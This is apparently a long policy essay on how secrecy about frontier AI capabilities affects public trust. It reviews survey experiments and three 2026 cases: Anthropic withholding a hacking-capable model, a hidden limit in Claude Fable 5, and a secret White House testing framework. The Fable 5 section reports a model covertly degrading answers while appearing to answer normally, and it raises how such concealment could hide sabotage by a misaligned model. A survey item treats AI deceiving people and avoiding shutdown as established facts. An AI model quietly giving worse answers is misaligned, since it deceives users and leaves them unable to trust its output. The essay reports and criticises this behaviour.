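Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI company has spent six months hiding a model that can break into most hospital computers. Readers learn both what the model can do and that the company hid it. If they then trust the company less, either fact could be the reason. The effect of secrecy is the part of their reaction that comes from knowing the company hid the model, and the effect of the information is the part that comes from knowing what the model can do.

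The two effects call for different responses. The company could have avoided any anger about the secrecy by announcing the model at once, but an early announcement would only have brought forward any fear of the model itself.

An experimenter could separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the information itself by writing three versions of a story about an AI company. In the "announced" version, the company tells the public about a model as soon as tests reveal what it can do. In the "hidden" version, the company says nothing until a newspaper exposes the model. A control version describes the company without mentioning the model. Readers of the announced and hidden versions learn about the same ability, so any difference between their responses is the effect of secrecy, while any difference between the announced and control groups is the effect of the information.

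Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how secrecy about a frontier model's capabilities affects public trust. Researchers have instead varied whether people read that an AI system is opaque, whether a company explains its technology, and whether news about a new advance concerns AI or something else.

### Opaque AI in public services

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in the United Kingdom react to AI that officials cannot understand. They analysed answers from 1,198 adults recruited through Prolific, an online survey panel. Each person read descriptions of three imaginary public services, which handled tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions.

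For each service, each person read one of five versions, chosen at random. In the baseline version, human officials did the work, often slowly or inconsistently. In the "benefits" version, an AI system did it faster and more consistently. The other three versions listed the same benefits and each added one problem: nobody could assess how the AI reached its decisions, the government could no longer manage without it, or citizens could hardly challenge it. After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how much they felt they had lost control over important decisions.

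| What people read | Average trust in government | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI brings benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI brings benefits, but nobody can assess its decisions | 2.66 | 5.43 |
| AI brings benefits, but the government depends on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI brings benefits, but citizens can hardly challenge it | 2.76 | 5.36 |

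Adding the paragraph about opacity to the description of AI's benefits lowered trust by about one point. That is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), a large effect for a single paragraph. Wuttke and colleagues report a smaller fall of 0.55 points because they compare opaque AI with human officials, so the half point of trust added by AI's benefits offsets part of the loss from opacity.

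However, the paragraph described more than opacity. In the tax version, the manufacturer "stubbornly refuses to disclose" its data and rules, "allegedly to protect trade secrets". Critics suspect that the AI favours wealthy taxpayers, and the system gives no reasons for its decisions. The experiment measured the combined effect of these details, so any loss of trust cannot be attributed to secrecy alone.

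The other two problems reduced trust almost as much as opacity did, although neither involved a manufacturer refusing to disclose information. People may trust a government less when they hear about any serious problem with its AI. If so, an AI company that hides a capability might lose no more trust than one that admits to an equally serious fault.

The bail version most resembles what frontier developers say, because its manufacturer cites "proprietary rights and security concerns". Its opacity paragraph lowered trust by about 0.9 points relative to the benefits version, compared with about 1.1 points in the tax and welfare versions. People might be slightly more forgiving of secrecy when the reasons given include security. But the stories differ in many other ways, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

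Everyone who read the opacity paragraph had, in effect, received a disclosure. Those who trusted the government most had read only about AI's benefits. In this survey, a government that kept quiet about its supplier's secrecy would have been trusted more than one that admitted it, at least until the secrecy was discovered. Wuttke and colleagues recommend that policymakers communicate openly about how they are dealing with such problems. That may be good advice, but none of the versions they tested described a government admitting a problem and then fixing it.

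The questions were also about government in general, including whether people could trust it "to always act in the best interests of its citizens", and not about the manufacturer, which was keeping the secret. Some readers may have blamed the government for buying a system it did not understand, whereas a company that hides its own model would have nobody to share the blame with.

### Companies that explain their technology

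*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025), from Singapore, is the study closest to the question of secrecy by AI companies. In February 2024, 600 people each rated 40 imaginary companies, and the researchers ignored each person's first 13 ratings as practice. The companies differed in their explanations, their attitude to society, the standards they followed, their data, and the range of situations their technology could handle. Each of these five characteristics had a good, a middling and a bad version.

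A company could give full explanations of how its technology worked, selective explanations or none. Compared with giving none, full explanations raised a company's rating by 1.82 points, more than any other characteristic, and selective explanations raised it by 0.87. Understanding the technology's benefits for society and listening to customers raised the rating by 1.52 points. When participants later chose between companies that each had one good characteristic, they picked the one that gave full explanations 72% of the time.

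By contrast, the AI's capability hardly mattered. A company whose AI could handle many complex situations scored only 0.14 points more than one whose AI could handle only standard ones. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people assumed any product would be good enough for their own needs. This is limited evidence that greater capability does not in itself make people trust a company more, though nobody in the study read about a capability that might harm them.

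The result for selective explanations is encouraging for developers that publish redacted reports, since partial openness helped about half as much as full openness. Prissé and colleagues suggest that selective explanations may look like an attempt to hide something, because these explanations helped slightly less when the technology was also of middling ability. But the difference was only about 0.2 points and could have other causes.

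Participants read one sentence saying that the company provided explanations but never saw the explanations themselves, so the experiment measured how people respond to a reputation for openness. Actual explanations might have reassured, bored or frightened them. The same sentence could also be true of a dishonest company that published misleading explanations, which is the danger O'Neill described.

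The explanations also concerned how the technology works, and a company could explain its chatbot in full while hiding a much stronger model. Rating one short list after another probably made participants pay more attention to transparency than they would in ordinary life. Most participants were Singaporeans recruited through Telegram groups, and many were probably students. Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI far more than Americans trust theirs.

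In a smaller American study, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people on Prolific which kinds of AI they would rather rely on. A "process-hidden" AI could not accurately say how it had reached a decision. A "machine-reasoning" AI could accurately explain its decisions, but its reasoning might feel foreign. A "human-reasoning" AI could also explain itself, and it approached problems as a thoughtful person would. The researchers told participants to assume that the AIs were equally accurate.

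A clear majority preferred human-reasoning AI in 5 of 16 uses, including bail decisions, advice about moral dilemmas and choosing which patient gets a scarce treatment. Many people had no preference for scheduling meetings or predicting the weather, and some favoured the process-hidden AI. Participants also said that a clear explanation would affect their trust more when the stakes were high, by 0.8 points on a 0-to-5 scale. People might therefore care far more about a secret model that can hack hospitals than about one that plans holidays.

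This is weaker evidence than the British experiment because every participant read all the descriptions, so Keswani and colleagues learned what people said they would prefer, not how much opacity changed their trust. Unlike the process-hidden kind, human-reasoning AI explained itself and thought in a familiar way, and people may have wanted it mainly for the familiarity. The process-hidden AI was also opaque because it couldn't explain itself, not because anyone was keeping a secret. With a frontier model, the hidden system may also be the more capable one, and people might accept some opacity in return for better results.

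### Governments that publish more

Participants in the Singapore study learned only that information was available. In an older set of experiments, people read the information itself, and the results were much less favourable to openness. *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in the Netherlands and three in South Korea, with 660 students in total. The Dutch students read about local air pollution policy, and the Korean students read about their national government's work against identity theft.

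Each experiment covered a different kind of openness. Some students read a complete account of how the government had made a decision. Others read a balanced description of a policy, including its drawbacks, or a clear and timely report of its results. Control groups read nothing. The students then used five-point scales to rate the government organisation's competence, honesty and benevolence (whether it cared about citizens).

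Openness did not significantly improve any of these ratings compared with the control groups. In South Korea, reading the full account of a decision lowered students' ratings of the organisation's competence by 0.93 points, reading the balanced description lowered them by 0.4, and reading about poor results lowered them by 1.06. In the Netherlands, students who read about poor results thought the organisation less competent than those who read about good results, but neither group differed significantly from the students who had read nothing.

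The students gave the government no clear credit for honesty when it published its own failures, even though it had a motive to hide them. Honesty is the rating one would most expect openness to improve. The students seem to have judged what they read and paid little attention to the fact that the government had published it. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues conclude that officials "should expect no wonders from transparency".

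They attribute the difference between the countries to culture, suggesting that Koreans had expected more of their government and so were more disappointed. This explanation is uncertain, because the Dutch and Korean students read about different problems and different levels of government, and the Korean groups were small. The control groups are another weakness. A student who has just read about identity theft may think less of the government because the problem is on her mind, however open or secretive the website was.

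A frontier developer that published embarrassing safety tests might lose trust much as the Korean government did, but disclosing a strong capability makes a developer look more competent. People who learned about the hospital-hacking model would have little reason to doubt the company's skill, but they might well wonder whether it cared about them. The students' experiments did not include information of this kind.

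*Latent transparency and trust in government*, by Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, reports two survey experiments on whether simply knowing that they could get information if they wanted it makes people trust government agencies more. Awareness of freedom of information rights either made no difference to trust or went with slightly lower trust.

This is hard to reconcile with the Singapore study, where a bare statement of openness had a large effect. Perhaps this is because the companies in Singapore seemed to explain themselves by choice, while an agency that answers information requests is only obeying the law. If people reward voluntary openness, a law that forced every AI developer to publish its capabilities might do less for trust than voluntary disclosure, even if it gave the public more information. But the Singapore participants compared dozens of companies that differed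 in openness, which would exaggerate the effect of transparency even if nobody cared about motives.

Being honest about using AI can even reduce trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research summaries, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI, apparently because using it seemed less legitimate. Trust fell less among people who liked AI or had confidence in its accuracy. These findings may not apply to a company announcing a powerful model, since it isn't admitting to something that some readers regard as a shortcut, as a writer who discloses using a chatbot is. Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt that people always reward candour, and they help explain why someone might prefer to keep quiet.

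### News about AI advances

The most frequently cited study on the effect of the information itself is easy to misread. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) surveyed 1,491 people from a nationally representative American panel in March and April 2024. They randomly assigned 744 people to read three short news excerpts about AI and 747 to read three about other scientific advances. After each excerpt, participants rated how much they agreed that they trusted the advance.

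| Topic | AI excerpt | Other excerpt | How much lower trust was for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An early-stage mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 standard deviations |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions such as Replika | Brain chemicals involved in romantic love | 1.22 standard deviations |

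People trusted the AI advance less in every case. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a plain-language summary by the same researchers, says that people "tend to mistrust AI when they read about it". The experiment does not show that reading about AI makes people trust it less, although the quote could be read that way. Every group read something, and nobody reported their trust in AI beforehand. The people who read about Replika might have trusted chatbot companions even less before reading the excerpt.

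The excerpts also differ in ways other than whether they mention AI. Replika is a product designed to win people's affection, which a reader can reasonably distrust, whereas the role of brain chemicals in love is a fact about the body that takes little trust to accept. The medical excerpts are the fairest comparison because both describe a possible way of helping cancer patients, and they showed the smallest difference. The choice of articles may therefore explain a good part of the larger differences.

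Nikolova and Angrisani also asked whether people understood each advance, thought it could benefit humanity, and felt afraid or excited. These answers accounted for about 90% of the trust gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in language. In medicine, the largest of the four factors was a lack of excitement, and understanding the advance made almost no difference. The largest factor was doubt about the benefit to humanity in relationships and fear in language.

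If this is right, a developer that wants people to accept a new capability would do better to show that it is useful than to explain it at length. People might respond much more warmly to a model that detects cancer than to one that finds flaws in software, however openly the developer described both. But participants reported their feelings and their trust at the same time, and the researchers did not vary the feelings separately. Someone who distrusted chatbots for another reason might also have called them frightening.

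In a survey experiment with 2,440 adults, Menon and Zhang found that forecasts of human-level AI barely changed people's views on policy. This is some evidence against the argument that companies must hide capabilities to avoid public alarm, because alarmed people would presumably want governments to act.

This evidence is limited, however. People can easily dismiss a forecast, especially if they have heard many confident predictions about technology, but a report that a company already has a model able to hack hospitals is harder to ignore. People can also become more anxious without changing their minds about policy, or may have wanted strict rules already. And the public-alarm argument is partly about what people might do, such as rush to withdraw their savings, which a question about policy does not measure.

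### People who know more about AI

Surveys can also compare people who already know different amounts about AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The researchers asked whether AI already had each of 16 abilities or when it would. They put the 24% of people who gave at least 12 correct answers in a high-knowledge group, and the 15% who gave seven or fewer in a low-knowledge group.

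People then read about expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals across many tasks, and superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly everything. Those who knew more were more likely to see both the main benefits and the main risks, and they wanted more caution.

| Share of each group who... | High knowledge | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
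| Called AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways a good reason not to | 72% | 62% | 56% |
| Called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Wanted expert-level AI never, or only once it is safe and controllable | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Wanted superhuman AI never, or only once it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

The pattern is clearer for risks than for benefits. For example, 55% of both high and low scorers agreed that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. High scorers were also warier of technology companies. Low scorers most often chose these companies to decide how to develop advanced AI, while high scorers preferred scientific organisations. About a quarter of high scorers trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

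The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that people with more knowledge "demand tighter safeguards". If knowledge caused these views, telling the public about frontier capabilities would probably make people less accepting of AI. Supporters of the consent argument could accept that result, but it would be unacceptable to companies that hope openness will win people over.

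However, there are several reasons to doubt that knowledge caused the differences:

- The test counted some beliefs about danger as knowledge. People gained points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, and fewer than half got each of these right. Someone who was already afraid of AI would be more likely to give the correct answers, even without having read any of the evidence.
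- Worry may lead to knowledge. A person who is anxious about AI has a reason to read about it, and 59% of high scorers often thought about its long-term effects.
- The groups differ in other ways. High scorers were older, richer and better educated on average, and 78% of low scorers had no college degree. Any of these differences could affect how people feel about risk and regulation.
- Careless answers could create some of the pattern. People who click through a survey at random will do badly on a knowledge test, and they will also give scattered answers about benefits and risks. This might help explain why low scorers saw less of both.

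Other measures of knowledge gave different results. In the same survey, 46% of people who called themselves advanced or expert in AI supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning and 39% of low scorers. Bryson Gillette lists all three groups among the most likely to hold this view. People who work with AI may know a lot about what it can do, but they also earn a living from it. In Singapore, participants who were better at identifying AI's characteristics gave AI companies slightly higher ratings.

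Everyone in the survey also read that many researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Since high and low scorers both read this, it cannot explain the differences between them, but it may have made them all more cautious.

In a larger survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. More knowledgeable people supported regulating AI more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and income. These demographic differences are therefore unlikely to fully explain the link between knowledge and support, although worry may still have led people to learn more about AI.

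Lundgren and Tallberg also found that trust in technology firms had no significant connection with support for regulation. A developer that earned trust by being open might face as much demand for regulation as before. This is a reason to measure trust and acceptance separately in experiments on secrecy, which could change one without the other.

The survey included an experiment on the content of regulation, not on disclosure. People chose between imaginary policies that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. They chose safety-first policies about 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. This preference was strongest among people who thought AI was risky and unpredictable. Disclosing a dangerous capability might strengthen the preference by making AI seem riskier, but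 Menon and Zhang's result suggests the change could be small.

### From imaginary companies to real ones

The Singapore study is the best available evidence on whether people prefer open AI companies to closed ones, and the British experiment is the best on how people react when they read that someone is withholding information. Neither compared a company that hid facts with one that volunteered the same facts. The two studies therefore suggest that people would dislike learning of a secret model, but they cannot be used to estimate how much trust an earlier announcement would have saved.

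The experiments also gave participants little justification for secrecy. In the British tax and welfare stories, the word "allegedly" cast doubt on the manufacturer's excuse, and the Singapore descriptions gave no reason for the lack of explanations. A frontier developer that withholds a method for breaking encryption can give a better reason. People who accept that reason might not mind the secrecy at all, but those who already think the company is dishonest might see the reason as another excuse.

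Participants in these experiments know nothing about an imaginary company except the few sentences they read, so each sentence can have a large effect. Many people already have an opinion of OpenAI or Sam Altman, and one more story about a hidden model may change it only slightly. But the story could also do more damage than the experiments suggest if it confirmed a suspicion people had held for years.

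The largest difference between the survey and everyday life may be attention. Wuttke and colleagues disabled the continue button for 30 seconds so that people would read each description, and about 99% could later identify its subject. Outside a survey, most people would never read a report about a company's unreleased models. Those who did might have forgotten it by the following week, whereas the researchers asked their questions immediately. A secret reported only in the specialist press could leave national opinion almost unchanged, even if it angered everyone who heard about it. One that led the evening news for a month could have a far greater effect than a single description read in a survey.

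## Three cases from 2026: a withheld model, a hidden limit and unpublished government tests

Three disputes in 2026 involved real secrets, and some of the people who reacted stood to lose work, money or influence, unlike participants in a survey experiment about an imaginary company. In April, Anthropic announced a model and refused to sell it to the public. In June, it released a model designed to give some researchers worse answers without telling them. In August, the White House finished its rules for testing frontier models and decided to show the rules only to the companies involved.

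### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff already had Claude Mythos Preview when some information about it became public. In March, after a data leak, Fortune reported that Anthropic had a new and more powerful model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

The official announcement followed on 7 April, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

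Anthropic described most of these finds only in general terms, but it gave three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a computer.

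Anthropic published a cryptographic hash for many flaws that nobody had fixed yet. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it does not reveal the document's contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had already written it in April. This lets a company keep a secret and later prove that it was telling the truth, but readers cannot check anything until the details come out.

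Eleven organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it eventually wanted to sell models of the same class, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It promised a public report on the project within 90 days. Google, which builds competing models, was one of the partners, so keeping the model away from competitors was probably not the main reason for withholding it.

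Some commentators approved. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a consequential breakthrough and a departure from how companies had previously released such models. He was writing the day after the announcement, too early for much independent testing, and attributed the figure of thousands of flaws to the company. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, in June called it reasonable to give a full model to a few organisations and a restricted one to everyone else while security teams continued their work.

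Others suspected advertising. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims. She was largely right. The repairs to OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux showed that those flaws were real, but not whether older tools would have found them with the same budget. The announcement also did not give the share of the model's reports that were false alarms. The partners could test the model for themselves, but they were not independent, because they had joined Anthropic in launching the project and were getting free use of the model.

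In June, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a document describing the models' abilities and safety tests. It includes outside hacking tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so the tests are reasonable evidence about the earlier model too. But they came two months after the announcement, and most readers would have to take the institute's word for the results.

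On 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class, on general sale. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company was now more confident in its safeguards. Nolan also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier.

The release fits Anthropic's stated plan fairly well, although anyone who had called the April warnings hype could take it as confirmation, since it came just as the company was courting investors. Anthropic had said it would sell such models once it could block dangerous outputs, and when someone asks Fable 5 for help with hacking, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The public therefore got most of the model without the hacking skill that had made Anthropic withhold it. In October the company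 also let qualified security professionals apply for its models' advanced hacking abilities, through three tiers of access.

### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had tried something similar seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many AI researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and complained that they could not reproduce its results. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. By the time it released the full model that November, two graduate students had already built their own copy, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

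Anthropic had better evidence for withholding a model in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI was predicting how people might misuse fluent text, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws in particular programs and to the people who had fixed them. But little harm followed in the months after GPT-2's cautious release, and nobody could tell whether the caution had prevented it or there had never been much danger. Anthropic faced the same problem. A company that withholds a model will usually find it hard to prove later that it was right, so it has good reason to let independent testers in beforehand.

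### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Most of Fable 5's safeguards were visible. When a filter detected a request about hacking or dangerous biology, the user saw a notice that a weaker model was answering. If a request was about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would still seem to answer normally, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user.

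Anthropic disclosed this in a passage of the 319-page system card. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, after another writer, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to it. The company listed methods such as changing the user's prompt, using "steering vectors" to shift the model's internal activity while it works, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, most of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

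Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers, who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it, so the company also wanted a technical barrier. Hiding the barrier probably made it harder to get around, because users who received a plausible answer instead of a refusal would have no reason to keep rewording the request until it got through.

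*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the protests began within hours. They came both from researchers who had long criticised Anthropic for keeping its models closed and from AI safety experts who usually side with it. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies talk about safety to justify behaving like monopolies. Earlier that year, developers had complained that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

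Some critics objected to the limit itself and would have done so even if it had been visible. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried, and so would gain power over them. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, worried about the effect on cancer and Alzheimer's research that depends on new AI methods. *Behold Mythos!* compared the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own.

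The concealment was a separate grievance. Users expect a tool to do what they ask or show a notice when it won't. Suppose a university researcher asks Fable 5 why her training run keeps failing, and the hidden safeguard weakens the advice. She might spend a week following it, or abandon a good idea because the best model on the market could not make it work. If she had seen a notice, she could have asked a colleague, tried another company's model, or complained if the filter had misclassified her as a frontier developer.

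Hiding the limit also affected people whose requests it never touched. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would not affect 99.97% of requests, but a user who got a disappointing answer could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it. Similarly, researchers who tested how well Fable 5 could do AI research might record a low score caused by the safeguard and give the public a false impression of the model.

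O'Neill's distinction between secrecy and deception helps to explain the anger. Anthropic also keeps its training methods secret, and few customers feel cheated by that. A weakened answer that looks like the best the model can do is much closer to deception, even if customers were warned about it somewhere in a very long document.

The hidden safeguard could also make sabotage by a misaligned model harder to detect. Anthropic's own risk assessment considers whether such a model could undermine research at other AI developers. Customers are among the people best placed to notice if that happens, but they might assume the safeguard caused any suspiciously bad answer.

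Some critics objected mainly to the concealment. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its rights to use visible filters for hacking and biology, though they were frustrating, and that the hidden safeguard was the damaging part. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had legitimate, if partly competitive, reasons for not wanting anyone else to build frontier models with Fable, but he called the original policy a serious mistake. Willison disliked the limit as well. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), he welcomed the end of the concealment but wrote that it would be much better to drop the restriction altogether.

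Anthropic ended the concealment in about a day but kept the restriction. On 10 June a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Under the policy in the revised system card of 11 June, requests about frontier AI development go to an Opus model, as hacking requests do, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic warned that its filters might block harmless requests more often while it refined the filters.

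Anthropic got into trouble by being fairly candid, which is awkward for advocates of disclosure. The protest started from the company's own description of the safeguard, not from users catching Fable 5 giving bad answers. If Anthropic had left that description out, there might have been no protest until somebody noticed the bad answers, and another company could decide that publishing less is safer. But the rule was public, people challenged it and the company changed it, which is roughly how second-order publicity should work.

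### The White House testing framework

In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would determine which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework for working with developers on these models, including government access up to 30 days before release.

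On 3 August, the White House confirmed that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials discussed it with staff from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three unnamed sources said that the administration did not intend to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details. Allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as "trusted partners", the organisations that would get early access to new models.

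Some of the framework's contents leaked anyway. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed national security risks, but did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download, although officials told companies they might add them later (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Some people in the industry felt they had little guidance. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, said nobody had a great understanding of what would get a model into trouble. The administration may have had fewer firm rules to hide than its critics assumed.

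There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed cyberattack benchmarks could help criminals evaluate and improve their own systems. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores meaningless.

Neither point justifies hiding the procedure, including who makes the decisions and what happens to a model that does badly. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Defenders of the secrecy also argued that the framework was still evolving. This is a weak excuse, because a government can publish rules and revise them later.

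The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the secrecy defeats the framework's purpose. In its view, people want a government evaluation so that somebody other than the developer can confirm that a model is safe enough to use. An evaluation can reassure them only if they know something about the evaluators and their standards. Otherwise they have to take the White House's word as well as the company's. They can't tell whether a model was approved because it is safe or because its developer has friends in the government, and they could suspect political motives behind a refusal too. Independent scholars can't determine the reasons for a decision because they can't examine the process.

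Cato accepts that officials should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it sees no such danger in publishing the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It concludes that a framework this obscure is "worse than no framework at all".

That conclusion goes too far, because testing can prevent harm as well as reassure people. If government testers found that a model could disable a power grid and persuaded its developer to delay release, they would protect people who had never heard of the framework. But Cato is probably right about trust. Most Americans already doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, and an approval without published reasons gives them little reason to change their minds. Private audits have the same weakness if nobody publishes the results.

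Secrecy may also make the framework less effective. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Officials nevertheless told the companies they planned to promote the framework at a public event later that month.

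In September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but not the framework's standards, requirements or structure. They predicted that secrecy would reduce public trust and favour the largest AI companies, but gave no data for the first prediction. The second is easier to believe, because a small developer cannot prepare for a review if only its bigger competitors know the rules.

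Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argued that officials had no legal authority for the process and were in effect choosing which companies could release their products. The administration calls the framework voluntary, but VandeHei later reported that the government had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which suggests that developers do not feel free to ignore it.

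The lawsuit has produced very little. The first batch of records, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026) wondered in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* whether "mostly blank pages" were the policy. The two sides then agreed on what the government would produce, but the government still refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

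Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details of that refusal, dated 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one:

- **The framework** is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government's reasons for withholding it included national security, and its letter warned that disclosing classified information could cause "grave damage".
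- **A draft executive order** from May was the only record that the government offered on the legal authority for the framework. It withheld the draft under an exemption that covers internal deliberations and legal advice.
- **The other 28 records** were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government argued that the names came from confidential customer lists. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were approving early users more than a month before they finished the framework.

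It is hard to believe that every sentence of those seven pages is dangerous. Axios had reported the definition of a covered model in August without obvious harm, although its sources may have left out the sensitive parts. By early November, the government had not released the framework, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

### How the secrets differed

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Fable 5's hidden limit | White House framework |
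|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could not see | The model, and details of flaws that nobody had fixed | Which answers Anthropic had weakened | The tests, the rules and the names of trusted partners |
| Who could not see it | Everyone except selected organisations | The users who got the answers | Everyone outside the government and the companies taking part |
| Whether anyone announced the secrecy | Anthropic did, after a leak had revealed the model | Anthropic did in its system card, but users got no notice | The order announced that the tests would be classified; news that the rules would stay private came from unnamed sources |
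| What changed | Anthropic sold a restricted model of the same class two months later | Anthropic made the limit visible within days | The government had published nothing by early November |

Fable 5's limit affected three requests in 10,000, making it by far the smallest of these secrets, but it provoked some of the angriest reactions. The amount of information withheld therefore seems a poor predictor of how people will respond. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from almost everyone, but nobody without access thought they were using it, whereas a researcher who received a weakened answer from Fable 5 believed it was the model's full-strength answer.

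Anthropic was criticised even though it had announced what it was keeping secret, but its critics could quote the company's rule for Fable 5 and say what was wrong with it. Critics of the White House had no text to quote, so much of their argument was about what officials might be doing, such as favouring their friends. The administration could not easily disprove these suspicions without publishing the framework. The secrecy of the tests comes closer to meeting the standard of second-order publicity than the secrecy of the rules, because a public order permits the tests to be kept secret but does not mention withholding the rules.

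Anthropic and the government also had different reasons to listen. Anthropic's customers can stop paying, and it could satisfy many of them by adding a notice, while citizens have to wait for the next election to change their government. The companies that know what the framework contains could speak up, but they may not want to annoy the officials who review their models.

### Expert anger and public opinion

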